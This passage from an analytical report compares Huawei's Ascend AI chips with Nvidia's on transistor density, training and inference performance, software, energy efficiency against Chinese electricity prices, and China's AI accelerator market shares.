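Huawei's roadmap raises transistor density from 155 million per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. The 2025 figure is suspicious because Ahmad and Wagner measured about 113 million on SMIC's N+3 process, which made Huawei's phone chip of late 2025. Huawei therefore seems to count more generously. Scaled down in proportion, the 2031 target would be about 290 million. That would still exceed the 224 million of Nvidia's Rubin, but five years after Rubin.

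Huawei can use folding to work around its lack of EUV machines, but Nvidia is also expected to stack logic in 2028, on a 1.6 nm process, in a generation named Feynman. Epoch AI puts Feynman's density above 500 million transistors per square millimetre, against 137 million for that year's Ascend.

### Training on Ascend

Labs first pretrain a model, running thousands of chips for weeks on an enormous body of text. They then adjust its behaviour in post-training, which usually needs far less computing. Pretraining is the hardest test for a cluster because all the chips work on one job and wait for each other. If each chip failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would have a failure about every four and a half hours. Huawei needs more chips than Nvidia to do the same amount of computing, so its clusters have more parts that can fail.

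Ascend's most famous failure came when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The failure is strong evidence of Ascend's weakness in training because both companies wanted the attempt to succeed.

Huawei trains its own models on Ascends. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and said they reached 30% of their peak speed. In January 2026 the AI developer Z.ai announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascends. Pretraining on Ascend is therefore possible, but Huawei's engineers could fix the chips' software themselves when training Pangu, and an image model is a smaller job than a leading language model.

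The evidence for DeepSeek's larger models is thinner. In June 2026 the government of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, a cluster equal on paper to about 800 H100s (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This shows that Ascends can post-train a very large model, but not whether they could have trained it from scratch.

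Leading Chinese labs still relied mainly on Nvidia for training in September 2026, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DTs are for running its models. Huawei said at that month's conference that tests of the 950DT had given "good results" and that many Chinese developers would begin training on it in 2027. iXBT reported in November that DeepSeek plans to pretrain its next generation, V5, on Ascend 950s. V5 would be the company's first major model to begin training on Huawei's chips.

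### Running models on Ascend

Ascends have a much better record at inference than at training. Huawei Cloud was serving DeepSeek's R1 on 910Bs and 910Cs in early 2025, and by June 2026 DeepSeek V4 was running on the Ascend 950 platform, TrendForce reports. Inference suits the chips better because separate groups of them can answer separate users, so a failure affects only some users, and because generating text depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

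The most detailed figures come from DeepSeek, through the Italian news site TecnoAndroid. In December 2026 its article *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reported that DeepSeek had raised the chip's text generation speed 2.75 times, from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, with slightly less delay for each user. That is about 30% of the speed of one Blackwell chip at the same responsiveness. In prefill, when the chip reads the prompt, the 950DT processed 26,030 tokens a second, a third of Blackwell's 77,740. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had used a rule of thumb that one Blackwell was worth four Ascends, but these results put the ratio closer to three.

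The generation result is plausible, because the 950DT has about a fifth of that Blackwell's FP8 arithmetic speed and half its memory bandwidth, and 30% lies between the two. The prefill result is odder, because prefill depends mostly on arithmetic and a third is well above a fifth. Perhaps DeepSeek has tuned its Ascend software more than its Nvidia software. Nvidia results can also vary widely with the choice of software. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same 72-chip rack produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another.

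DeepSeek also calculates that a 950DT earns about €15 an hour at its off-peak prices, compared with €41 for a Blackwell-class chip, and says it recovers the cost of either about equally fast. But a 950DT cost about $37,000 in September, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a B300. At those prices, the 950DT would take more than twice as long to pay for itself, because it earns 37% as much for 93% of the price. DeepSeek may have bought its 950DTs before prices rose or got a large discount, and Blackwells may cost far more inside China, where Nvidia can't sell them directly.

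DeepSeek's figures deserve more weight than Huawei's marketing claims because DeepSeek is a customer. But it designed the model around the chip, and it benefits if people believe it can do without Nvidia. No outsider seems to have published a test of an Ascend SuperPoD comparable to those SemiAnalysis runs on Nvidia's racks. Epoch AI considers the available production results too few to conclude that Huawei's systems make up for its weaker chips. A chip with a third of a Blackwell's performance is still useful to a Chinese company that can't get a Blackwell.

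### CANN, CUDA and the value of captive users

DeepSeek's 2.75-fold gain came from software and model design on the same chip. Huawei's software layer, CANN, has existed since 2018, but Epoch AI judges it years behind Nvidia's CUDA and thinks users therefore get a smaller share of an Ascend chip's advertised speed.

Part of the difficulty was in the hardware. Older Ascends apply one instruction to a whole block of numbers at once, which is efficient but awkward for irregular work. CUDA programs instead run as many small threads that can follow different paths. The 950 supports both styles and can fetch data from memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512, which helps when the data is scattered. Huawei spent scarce silicon on these changes even as it made the dies smaller, so it evidently saw programming as a serious weakness.

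It has also given much of the software away. Xu promised to open-source most of CANN by the end of 2025, and early the next year Huawei (2026) said CANN was fully open source and supported PyTorch and vLLM, two programs widely used by AI developers. Huawei has also promised outside developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power a year, as much as five CloudMatrix 384s.

CUDA has had years of use by demanding customers, which CANN lacked. Leading labs push Nvidia's chips to their limits and find faults, which Nvidia fixes and takes into account when designing its next chip. Export controls could give Huawei the same benefit by leaving Chinese labs with few other chips to use. Epoch AI, which generally thinks the controls work, takes this possibility seriously. Chinese labs also publish more of their methods than American labs do, so Huawei can learn more from each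 of them.

Xu said that after DeepSeek released its models, customers sent Huawei many complaints and suggestions about Ascend, which led to the decision to open CANN. DeepSeek has since rewritten its main software libraries for Ascend. It has also promoted TileLang, a programming language in which a lab writes its code once and each chipmaker adapts a single layer underneath. That reduces labs' dependence on CUDA, but it also limits any future dependence on CANN. A lab whose code runs on Ascend through TileLang could move to Cambricon, or back to Nvidia.

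This is the best technical evidence that restricting Nvidia helped Huawei, because without the restrictions few labs would have put so much work into a slower chip. Beijing shares the responsibility, since it held back the H200s that would have relieved the pressure. So far, labs have used Ascends mostly for inference. Those that train on Nvidia's chips and run their models on Huawei's don't encounter the faults in CANN's training software, where R2 failed. DeepSeek's V5 would test that software properly if the lab pretrains it on Ascends.

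## Energy accounts: the efficiency gap and cheap electricity

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, so its systems use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Its defenders reply that China has plenty of cheap power. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that the American strategy backfired and notes that China subsidized energy to offset its chips' inefficiency. China has a large advantage over the United States in electricity supply, but its power is cheaper mainly in a few inland provinces.

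### Performance per watt

Performance per watt is a system's computing speed divided by the electrical power it uses. A watt is a joule per second, so the measure also gives the number of operations per joule. Costs are easier to calculate with the inverse, kilowatts per PFLOPS, where a lower figure is better.

A transistor uses energy each time it switches, because switching charges or drains a small capacitance. The energy is proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. A newer process node has smaller transistors and shorter wires, which lowers C, and it usually runs at a lower V. If both fall by 15%, each switch takes 0.85³, or about 61%, as much energy. Huawei's chips are made on older nodes than Nvidia's, so they don't get these savings. Designers can make up some of the difference by spreading the work over more transistors and running them slowly at a low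 voltage, but that takes extra silicon, which Huawei can't easily spare.

Epoch AI estimates that processors use about 40% of the power in a leading AI data centre, and the rest goes to other server parts, the network, cooling and losses. Comparing whole systems is therefore more useful than comparing chips.

### Huawei's systems against Nvidia's

The best-known comparison comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote for SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reproduces the numbers. CloudMatrix draws about 559 kW and reaches 300 PFLOPS at FP16, while Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 145 kW and reaches 180 PFLOPS. Huawei's system therefore uses 2.3 times as much power per PFLOPS, at 1.87 kW compared with Nvidia's 0.81 kW.

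Other estimates of the efficiency gap range from about 2.1 to 2.6 times. Patel and colleagues give 2.6 in their subtitle and 2.5 in their text, where CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's rack instead of 3.9. If each Blackwell does 2.25 PFLOPS instead of 2.5, Nvidia's rack reaches about 160 PFLOPS and the gap shrinks to 2.1. All these figures use estimated power at full load, and nobody seems to have published measurements. SMIC's manufacturing doesn't explain the gap, since most 910C dies probably came from TSMC.

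A similar calculation is possible for the newer Ascend 950. Huawei lists a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs at about 100 kW, with 31.1 PFLOPS at FP16 and 58.8 at FP8. NVIDIA gives 288 PFLOPS at FP16 and 1,260 at FP8 for its 72-chip Rubin rack. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from a server maker, puts that rack's power at roughly 190 to 230 kW.

| System | Power, kW | kW per PFLOPS at FP16 | kW per PFLOPS at FP8 | Watts per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
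|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell rack | 145 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 252 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 559 | 1.87 | 1.87 (no FP8 mode) | 455 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet | About 100 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 390 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 190–230 | 0.66–0.80 | 0.15–0.18 | 135–165 |

Huawei's new cabinet is less efficient than CloudMatrix at FP16 and only slightly more efficient at FP8. Each 950DT has smaller dies and does about 0.49 PFLOPS at FP16, compared with 0.78 for a 910C. At FP8 the cabinet uses about 4 times as much energy per operation as a Blackwell rack and 9 to 11 times as much as a Rubin rack. The gap is smaller for memory bandwidth, where the cabinet uses 1.55 times as much power per unit of bandwidth as Blackwell and 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as Rubin.

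The 100 kW figure could be too high or too low. It may be a maximum, since Huawei also describes the power supply as 100 kW. But it leaves out the cabinets that connect the system. A full 8,192-chip SuperPoD has 32 of those in addition to its 128 compute cabinets, according to Techzine.

In DeepSeek's tests on real work, a 950DT generated text at about 30% of a Blackwell's speed and read prompts at about a third. The cabinet figure works out to 1.56 kW per Ascend, and Nvidia's rack to 2.0 kW per Blackwell. On those numbers, an Ascend uses about 2.6 times as much energy as a Blackwell for each token it writes and 2.3 times as much for each token it reads. So the CloudMatrix ratio is still a fair guide to inference against Blackwell.

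This comparison will be out of date once Rubin is common. Epoch AI quotes Nvidia's claim that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. Nvidia also claims up to 10 times as many tokens on its product page, and up to 30 times as many on one DeepSeek model in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, though SemiAnalysis has yet to review that result. The FP8 figures in the table imply a gain of only 2.2 to 2.7 times. Nvidia picked workloads that suit Rubin, but even the smallest of these gains would more than double Huawei's disadvantage.

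### From power to money

The electricity bill for a given amount of computing has three factors:

electricity cost per unit of computing = power per unit of computing × cooling overhead × price of electricity

Engineers measure cooling overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the power a whole site draws divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and losses add a fifth to the power the equipment uses.

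American industrial customers paid an average of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in August 2026, up 7.3% from a year earlier, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Data centres are usually classed as commercial customers, who paid an average of 14.47 cents, though the largest sites negotiate their own contracts.

Chinese electricity prices vary widely by region. In Henan, a central province, the largest users paid about 0.64 yuan per kilowatt-hour under the August 2026 tariff published by Pingdingshan Municipal Government. They also pay a monthly charge for peak demand, which adds about 0.04 yuan per kilowatt-hour at a site that runs around the clock. The total is about 10 cents at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, slightly above the American industrial average. China Electronics News (2026) reports a much lower delivered price of 0.398 yuan, or 5.9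 cents, in Qingyang, a data centre hub in the north-western province of Gansu.

Chinese industry pays more for electricity than American industry on average, contrary to common belief. Energy-intensive industries paid 7.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 6.3 in the United States in 2024, according to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported by Dawn. In 2025, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*, European prices were about twice American ones and about 50% above Chinese ones, which makes China's average roughly a third higher than America's. In Fortune (2026), Baidu's finance chief, Henry He, contrasted 5 cents in Gansu and Ningxia with 40 in some parts of the United States. No state on the American mainland averaged more than about 29 cents in August, so he was comparing China's cheapest power with some of America's most expensive.

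With a PUE of 1.2 in both countries, one PFLOPS of FP16 computing that runs for a year costs:

- 0.81 kW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours × 9.64 cents = about $820 on Nvidia's Blackwell rack in the United States
- 1.87 kW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours × 10 cents = about $1,970 on CloudMatrix in Henan
- 1.87 kW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours × 5.9 cents = about $1,160 on CloudMatrix in Qingyang

If Chinese chips use 2.3 times as much power for the same work, the electricity bills are equal when the Chinese electricity price is 1 ÷ 2.3, or about 43%, of the American price. The break-even price depends on how work is measured and on the American price.

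| Comparison | Huawei's power use relative to Nvidia's | Break-even Chinese price if the US price is 9.64 cents | If it is 14.47 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix and Blackwell, FP16 | 2.3 times | 4.2 cents | 6.3 cents |
| 950DT and Blackwell, text generation in DeepSeek's tests | 2.6 times | 3.7 cents | 5.6 cents |
| 950DT and Blackwell, FP8 | 4.2 times | 2.3 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 950DT and Blackwell, memory bandwidth | 1.55 times | 6.2 cents | 9.3 cents |
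| 950DT and Rubin, FP8 | 9–11 times | About 1 cent | About 1.4 cents |

Qingyang's electricity price of 5.9 cents is low enough to offset the gap in memory bandwidth. It offsets the CloudMatrix gap only if the American operator pays the commercial rate, and no plausible price offsets the FP8 gap with Rubin.

### Electricity beside the price of chips

The efficiency gap and cheap electricity matter less than they seem, because chips cost far more than the electricity they use. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site full of Blackwell racks costs a total of $8.5 million a year per megawatt. Electricity for a megawatt of equipment running at full load, with a PUE of 1.2 and at the US industrial price, costs about $1 million a year, or 12% of that total.

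The same comparison is possible for Huawei. If one Blackwell generates text as fast as 3.3 Ascend 950DTs, the chips and their electricity cost roughly this much over four years, using September's price of $37,000 for a 950DT and Epoch AI's assumption of $40,000 for a Blackwell-class chip:

| | One Blackwell, US | 3.3 Ascend 950DTs, Henan | 3.3 Ascend 950DTs, Qingyang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $40,000 | $123,000 | $123,000 |
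| Electricity | $8,200 | $21,900 | $12,900 |
| Total | $48,200 | $144,900 | $135,900 |

Free electricity would save the Qingyang operator $12,900, but the Ascends cost $83,000 more than the Blackwell. Even at the $20,000 that Epoch AI first assumed for a 950DT, the Ascends would cost about $27,000 more. A Chinese company can't order a Blackwell at the American price, so this compares the two countries' costs, not options available to any one buyer.

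Chinese sources give electricity a much larger share of costs. He told Fortune's audience that power can make up about 35% of the cost of inference, and China Electronics News puts it at 60% of data centre spending. The 60% probably excludes chip purchases or describes ordinary data centres, whose servers are cheaper. He's figure is believable for cheaper AI chips. An Ascend 910C board cost about 90,000 yuan ($13,400) at the start of 2026 and uses about $6,100 of electricity over four years at 10 cents per kWh, so electricity is 31% of the combined cost. For a 950DT at $37,000, the share is only about 15%. Electricity's share falls as shortages push up chip prices.

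The efficiency gap still matters after an operator has paid for its chips. Electricity is then one of the main costs of running them, so an inefficient chip becomes uneconomic sooner than an efficient one. The gap matters even more at a site with a fixed power supply.

### Discounts for Chinese chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres that use Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* lists the provinces as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia and puts the discounted price at about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents at the time) per kilowatt-hour. The companies had complained to regulators about the extra cost of running Huawei and Cambricon chips, according to the Financial Times report as quoted by Trivium China (2025).

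Beijing itself had created much of that cost. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) links the higher bills to the Chinese government's ban on certain Nvidia chips that September. The electricity discounts are therefore better evidence of Beijing's willingness to pay to keep Nvidia out than of damage from the American controls.

How generous the electricity discounts are depends on which Nvidia chip is the comparison. If Chinese chips use g times as much power for the same work, a discount of 1 − 1/g keeps the electricity bill unchanged. Tom's Hardware reports that replacing Nvidia's H20 with Chinese chips raised power use by 30–50%, so a discount of 23–33% would offset the increase. Halving the price would leave companies that made the switch with smaller bills than before. Compared with Blackwell, Chinese chips use 2.3 times as much power, so the discount would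 have to reach 57%.

The 50% cut and the 0.4 yuan price don't fit together well, because they imply a starting price of 0.8 yuan. In February 2026, the grid tariff for large industrial users in Shaanxi, which borders both Gansu and Inner Mongolia, was about 0.61 yuan, and going from that to 0.4 is a cut of about a third. Qingyang's 0.398 yuan price also comes from a scheme that supplies the site with power from nearby wind and solar farms, and China Electronics News attributes the low price to the power supply, not to the choice of chips. Some data centres might pay about 0.4 yuan whatever chips they use.

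The reports of the discounts rely on unnamed sources, and the support in published local policies looks more modest. Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, offers a single grant of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), less than the price of one 950DT, to computing projects on Chinese hardware that win national honours or take on national pilot work. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, offers companies computing subsidies and electricity rewards (Zhang and Xu, 2026).

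Cutting the electricity price from 0.61 to 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour saves about 13,000 yuan over four years for a 910C and slightly more for a 950DT. The saving is about 14% of the 910C's price at the start of 2026, which is a real incentive, but between 5% and 6% of the 950DT's price. The memory shortage has added at least 40,000 yuan to the 950DT's price, at least three times what the discount would save.

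### Moving data centres to the power

China is also moving computing to where power is cheap. Its "east data, west computing" programme, launched in early 2022, encourages companies to build data centres near the large solar and wind farms of the west. The programme started months before the October 2022 chip rules, so it can't be a response to them. It also has a separate aim of using electricity that would otherwise go to waste.

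Grid operators in western China often turn down wind and solar farms (known as curtailment) because local users and power lines can't take all their output. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026), a Carnegie China commentary, finds that the largest computing clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the highest curtailment. China's June 2026 energy plan treats computing as a load for the grid to plan around and calls for direct connections between data centres and clean power. Ma thinks Beijing wants data centres to absorb renewable capacity at home as its clean energy exports meet resistance abroad.

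Hu and Ma (2026), in *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects*, report that Qingyang's AI computing capacity passed 100,000 PFLOPS by the end of 2025, and that Gansu province plans more than 150,000 in 2026. They don't give the number format, but at FP16, 100,000 PFLOPS would equal about 330 CloudMatrix systems.

The usual objection to the programme is the distance between western data centres and users in the east. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains that western sites take work such as offline analysis and backup storage, while services that need a quick response stay in the east. Distance is less of a limit for AI than for many other services. A signal takes roughly 20 milliseconds to travel from Shanghai to Gansu and back through optical fibre, and a chatbot usually needs far longer than that to start its answer. Training can happen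 anywhere with enough power and chips.

Idle data centres are a more serious problem. In August 2022 Gansu's provincial government refused to support new clusters in any city or prefecture where less than half of the existing racks were in use a year after opening. A 950DT costs about $9,250 a year if its owner spreads the price over four years. Moving it from a site where electricity costs 10 cents per kWh to Qingyang saves about $670 a year, but that saving disappears if the chip does 6–7% less work there than it would have done in the east.

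The west also has a cooler climate, which Xinhua's *AI token boom gives new value to northwest China's computing hub* (2026) lists among its attractions. If a Chinese site had a PUE of 1.1 and an American one 1.2, the break-even electricity price for CloudMatrix would rise from 43% to 47% of the American price. That helps, but it is much too little to close the gap. Much of the region is also dry, which makes evaporative cooling harder to use.

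### Power that is available

China's stronger advantage is the amount of power it can supply. Patel and colleagues wrote that China had "no power constraints, just silicon constraints" and that since 2011 it had added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid has. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centres will need.

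Chinese forecasters are more cautious. Lianhe Ratings, a Chinese credit rating agency, expects supply and demand to be in "tight balance" in 2026, with shortages at peak hours in some areas (*2026 年电力行业分析*, 2026). Zhitongcaijing's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026* reports a similar forecast from the power industry's federation, with tight supply in some regions in summer. These forecasts are compatible with the more relaxed view, since a country can have plenty of capacity over a year and still run short on a hot evening after solar generation stops, when data centres that run day and night still need power.

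Huawei's chips need very little of China's electricity. At about 1.5 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would draw about 2.7 gigawatts, or about 24 billion kilowatt-hours if they ran all year. China uses more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, and IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* projects that its consumption will grow by 5.5% in 2026. The new Ascends would account for less than 5% of that growth.

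In the United States, data centres often get their chips before they get power. Developers must wait for utilities to study and approve each grid connection, and ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) proposes rewarding grid operators for shortening those studies. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* says that technology companies plan around product cycles, while power systems take much longer to build. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* expects data centres to grow from about 5% of American electricity demand to about 9% by 2030 and to take up nearly half of the planned new capacity.

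American companies would pay more to get power sooner. In Epoch AI's cost model, doubling the industrial price of electricity would add about 12% to the cost of a Blackwell site, far less than the cost of leaving the chips idle. Performance per watt also matters more to them, because it determines how much computing a fixed power connection can support. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips with 700,000 PFLOPS at FP8. The same site could power about 53,000 Ascend 950DTs, with roughly 49,000 PFLOPS. NVIDIA's figure relies on software that it says fits up to 40% more chips into the same power budget. Without that software, the Rubin site would still provide about ten times as much computing as the Ascend site.

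China, by contrast, has spare power but too few chips. To match the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips, roughly 26 times as many as planned. Those chips would need around 70 gigawatts, more than twice the roughly 30 gigawatts that all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. China could perhaps find that much electricity by 2030 if Goldman Sachs is right about its spare capacity. But Huawei can't make that many chips, even with cheaper power.

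Spare electricity has not been enough to close the gap in AI spending between China and the United States. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. Ma suggests that Chinese companies spend less partly because they use state-backed data centres, and the shortage of chips is probably another reason.

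American power delays could still help China by keeping some of Nvidia's chips switched off, but Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even if half of Nvidia's chips were waiting for power, Huawei's Ascend chips would provide less than 8% as much computing as the half in use.

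## Sales figures: who supplies China's AI chips

Nvidia was still the largest single supplier of AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, although Chinese companies together sold more. The market research firm IDC counted 2.008 million accelerators shipped between January and June, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000.

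IDC put Nvidia's 2025 total at about 2.2 million cards, or 55% of the market, according to Reuters' *Chinese GPU and AI chipmakers captured nearly 41%* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* gives the totals for the main Chinese suppliers. T-Head is Alibaba's chip unit and Kunlunxin is Baidu's, while Cambricon and Hygon design chips and sell them to other companies.

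| Supplier | 2025, chips | Share | First half of 2026, chips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 7% | About 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | About 116,000 | 3% | About 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | About 116,000 | 3% | About 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | | | About 60,000 | 3% |
| Whole market | About 4 million | | 2.008 million | |

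IDC's percentage changes imply a market of about 1.9 million chips in the first half of 2025, with Nvidia at 64%. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, while all other suppliers together sold about 640,000 more. Huawei accounted for at most 270,000 of that increase, so its smaller rivals together added more sales than it did.

Huawei's share of the whole market rose from about 16% to 28% over that year. If Nvidia's sales had held steady, Huawei's share would have risen only to about 22%. Roughly half the gain therefore came from Huawei selling more chips, and the rest from Nvidia selling fewer.

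Sales also shifted from graphics processing units (GPUs), the flexible type of chip that Nvidia makes, to more specialised accelerators, including Huawei's. GPU sales fell 26% to 991,000, while sales of specialised accelerators rose nearly 80% to 1.016 million. IDC says four Chinese companies, Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon, sold 95% of the specialised chips, but according to its other figures they sold at most 922,000, or 91%.

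### Why Nvidia's share can be 34%, 8% and zero

Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). The 95% is Nvidia's own figure for its peak, and Tom's Hardware considers it hard to verify. The 0% fairly describes Nvidia's licensed sales at the time. In its annual report from early 2026, Nvidia reported about $60 million of licensed H20 sales after August 2025 and no revenue yet from licensed H200s.

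IDC didn't specify which Nvidia accelerators it counted in China or whether they included smuggled ones. Timing explains part of the difference from Huang's figure of zero, because Nvidia sold H20s legally until April 2025. But IDC's figures imply that Nvidia delivered about a million cards in the second half of 2025. At an assumed $10,000 each, $60 million would buy only 6,000 H20s.

The 2026 count is just as puzzling. Nvidia (2026) reported that Hopper chips for China brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July, which means less than $890 million. At an assumed $20,000 per chip, that is under 45,000 chips, or less than 7% of the 678,000 that IDC counted. The rest could be smuggled chips, stock Chinese server makers had bought earlier, or weaker cards that the American limits don't cover.

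The 8% is the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from customers headquartered in China, not a market share. Observer calculated it from the same quarterly filing ($7.9 billion out of $96.2 billion). Nvidia assigns revenue by the location of the customer's head office, so the figure can include chips that a Chinese company installs in Malaysia. It also includes gaming cards, but leaves out chips that Chinese companies obtain through server makers based in Taiwan.

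The $7.9 billion was nearly double the figure for the same quarter of 2025. Licensed Hopper chips brought in less than $0.9 billion, so Chinese customers spent about $7 billion on other Nvidia products, probably including many chips for data centres abroad. They spent $12.4 billion on Nvidia products in the first half of its financial year. Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in all of 2026, so Chinese companies may still be spending more on Nvidia's products than on Huawei's AI chips.

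The share of Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China has fallen, mostly because its sales elsewhere have grown so fast. Nvidia's *Segment Information* shows that revenue from these customers fell from $25.0 billion in the year to January 2025 to $19.7 billion the following year, or from 19% to 9% of the total.

Two banks' estimates for Huawei also look inconsistent with IDC's. Morgan Stanley forecast in May that Huawei would take 62% of China's domestic accelerator market in 2026, Cambricon 14%, and Baidu and Alibaba about 5% each, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*. 陳's *中國國產AI晶片爆發* reported in September 2025 that Bernstein gave Huawei 23% and Nvidia and AMD together 71%, but did not state the period these figures covered.

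| Figure | What it measures | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 34% | Share of all AI accelerators shipped in China (IDC) | First half of 2026 |
| Nvidia, 8% | Share of Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China | Quarter to 26 July 2026 |
| Nvidia, zero | Nvidia's share of the Chinese market (Huang) | October 2025 |
| Huawei, 28% | Share of all AI accelerators shipped in China (IDC) | First half of 2026 |
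| Huawei, 62% | Forecast share of the domestic market, probably by revenue (Morgan Stanley) | All of 2026 |
| Huawei, 23% | Share of the whole market (Bernstein) | Reported September 2025 |

Huawei supplied about 43% of the non-Nvidia chips in IDC's count. If Morgan Stanley's 62% is a share of revenue in a market without Nvidia, the two figures are compatible as long as Huawei's chips sell for about twice the average price of its rivals' chips. That is plausible, since the rivals' chips are mostly weaker.

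### From chips to computing power

Market share by number of chips counts an H20 the same as a B200. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore counts chips in H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does. On that measure, an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100s. *Delta-Matching* (2026), a paper on training models with 8-bit numbers, gives the B200's peak performance as 4.5 PFLOPS, or about 2.3 H100s.

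Huawei's 572,000 chips were presumably a mix of 910Cs, each equivalent to 0.8 Nvidia H100s, and 950PRs, each equivalent to about 0.5. An even split would give about 373,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's total depends on which chips IDC counted.

| If Nvidia's 678,000 chips were all | Nvidia's H100-equivalents | Nvidia's share of the two companies' total |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | About 100,000 | 21% |
| H200 | 678,000 | 65% |
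| B200 | About 1.5 million | 80% |

By number of chips, Nvidia had 54% of the two companies' total. The real mix must lie between these extremes, so Nvidia's 34% share of the market could mean either a large lead or a large deficit in computing power. Huawei may already have been ahead in 2025, when more of Nvidia's chips were probably H20s. If all 2.2 million Nvidia cards that year had been H20s, they would have added up to 330,000 H100-equivalents, against nearly 600,000 for Huawei's 812,000 chips. The difference would have been smaller for buyers who mainly run models, because the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

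Counting a 910C as 0.8 of an H100 also overstates Huawei's chip on 8-bit work, where it equals about 0.4 of an H100 by advertised specifications. *Delta-Matching* cites a real speedup of about 1.7 times, rather than the advertised two, when an H100 switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers for the central matrix calculations. With that speedup, a 910C would equal about 0.47 of an H100.

### Huawei and its Chinese rivals

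Huawei sold about four times as many accelerators as T-Head, its nearest Chinese rival, in the first half of 2026. Its lead in computing power is probably larger, because Huawei's 910C has more than five times the processing performance of Nvidia's H20, while Tom's Hardware describes T-Head's Zhenwu 810E, launched in January, as largely comparable to the H20.

Huawei's lead isn't growing. IDC put its share of Chinese suppliers' shipments at about half in 2025. In the first half of 2026 the share was probably about 46%, assuming that foreign suppliers other than Nvidia kept the 4% of the market they had in 2025. Cambricon grew faster than Huawei and sold almost as many chips in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, but it would have to sell far more in the second half to reach the 500,000 it hoped to sell that year.

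Some of these companies have grown quickly from a small base. Cambricon's revenue rose from about 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 2.88 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, when it made a profit. Moore Threads, a GPU designer founded by a former Nvidia executive, took in 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Moore Threads' first-half revenue was about 4% of what Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in an average six months of 2026.

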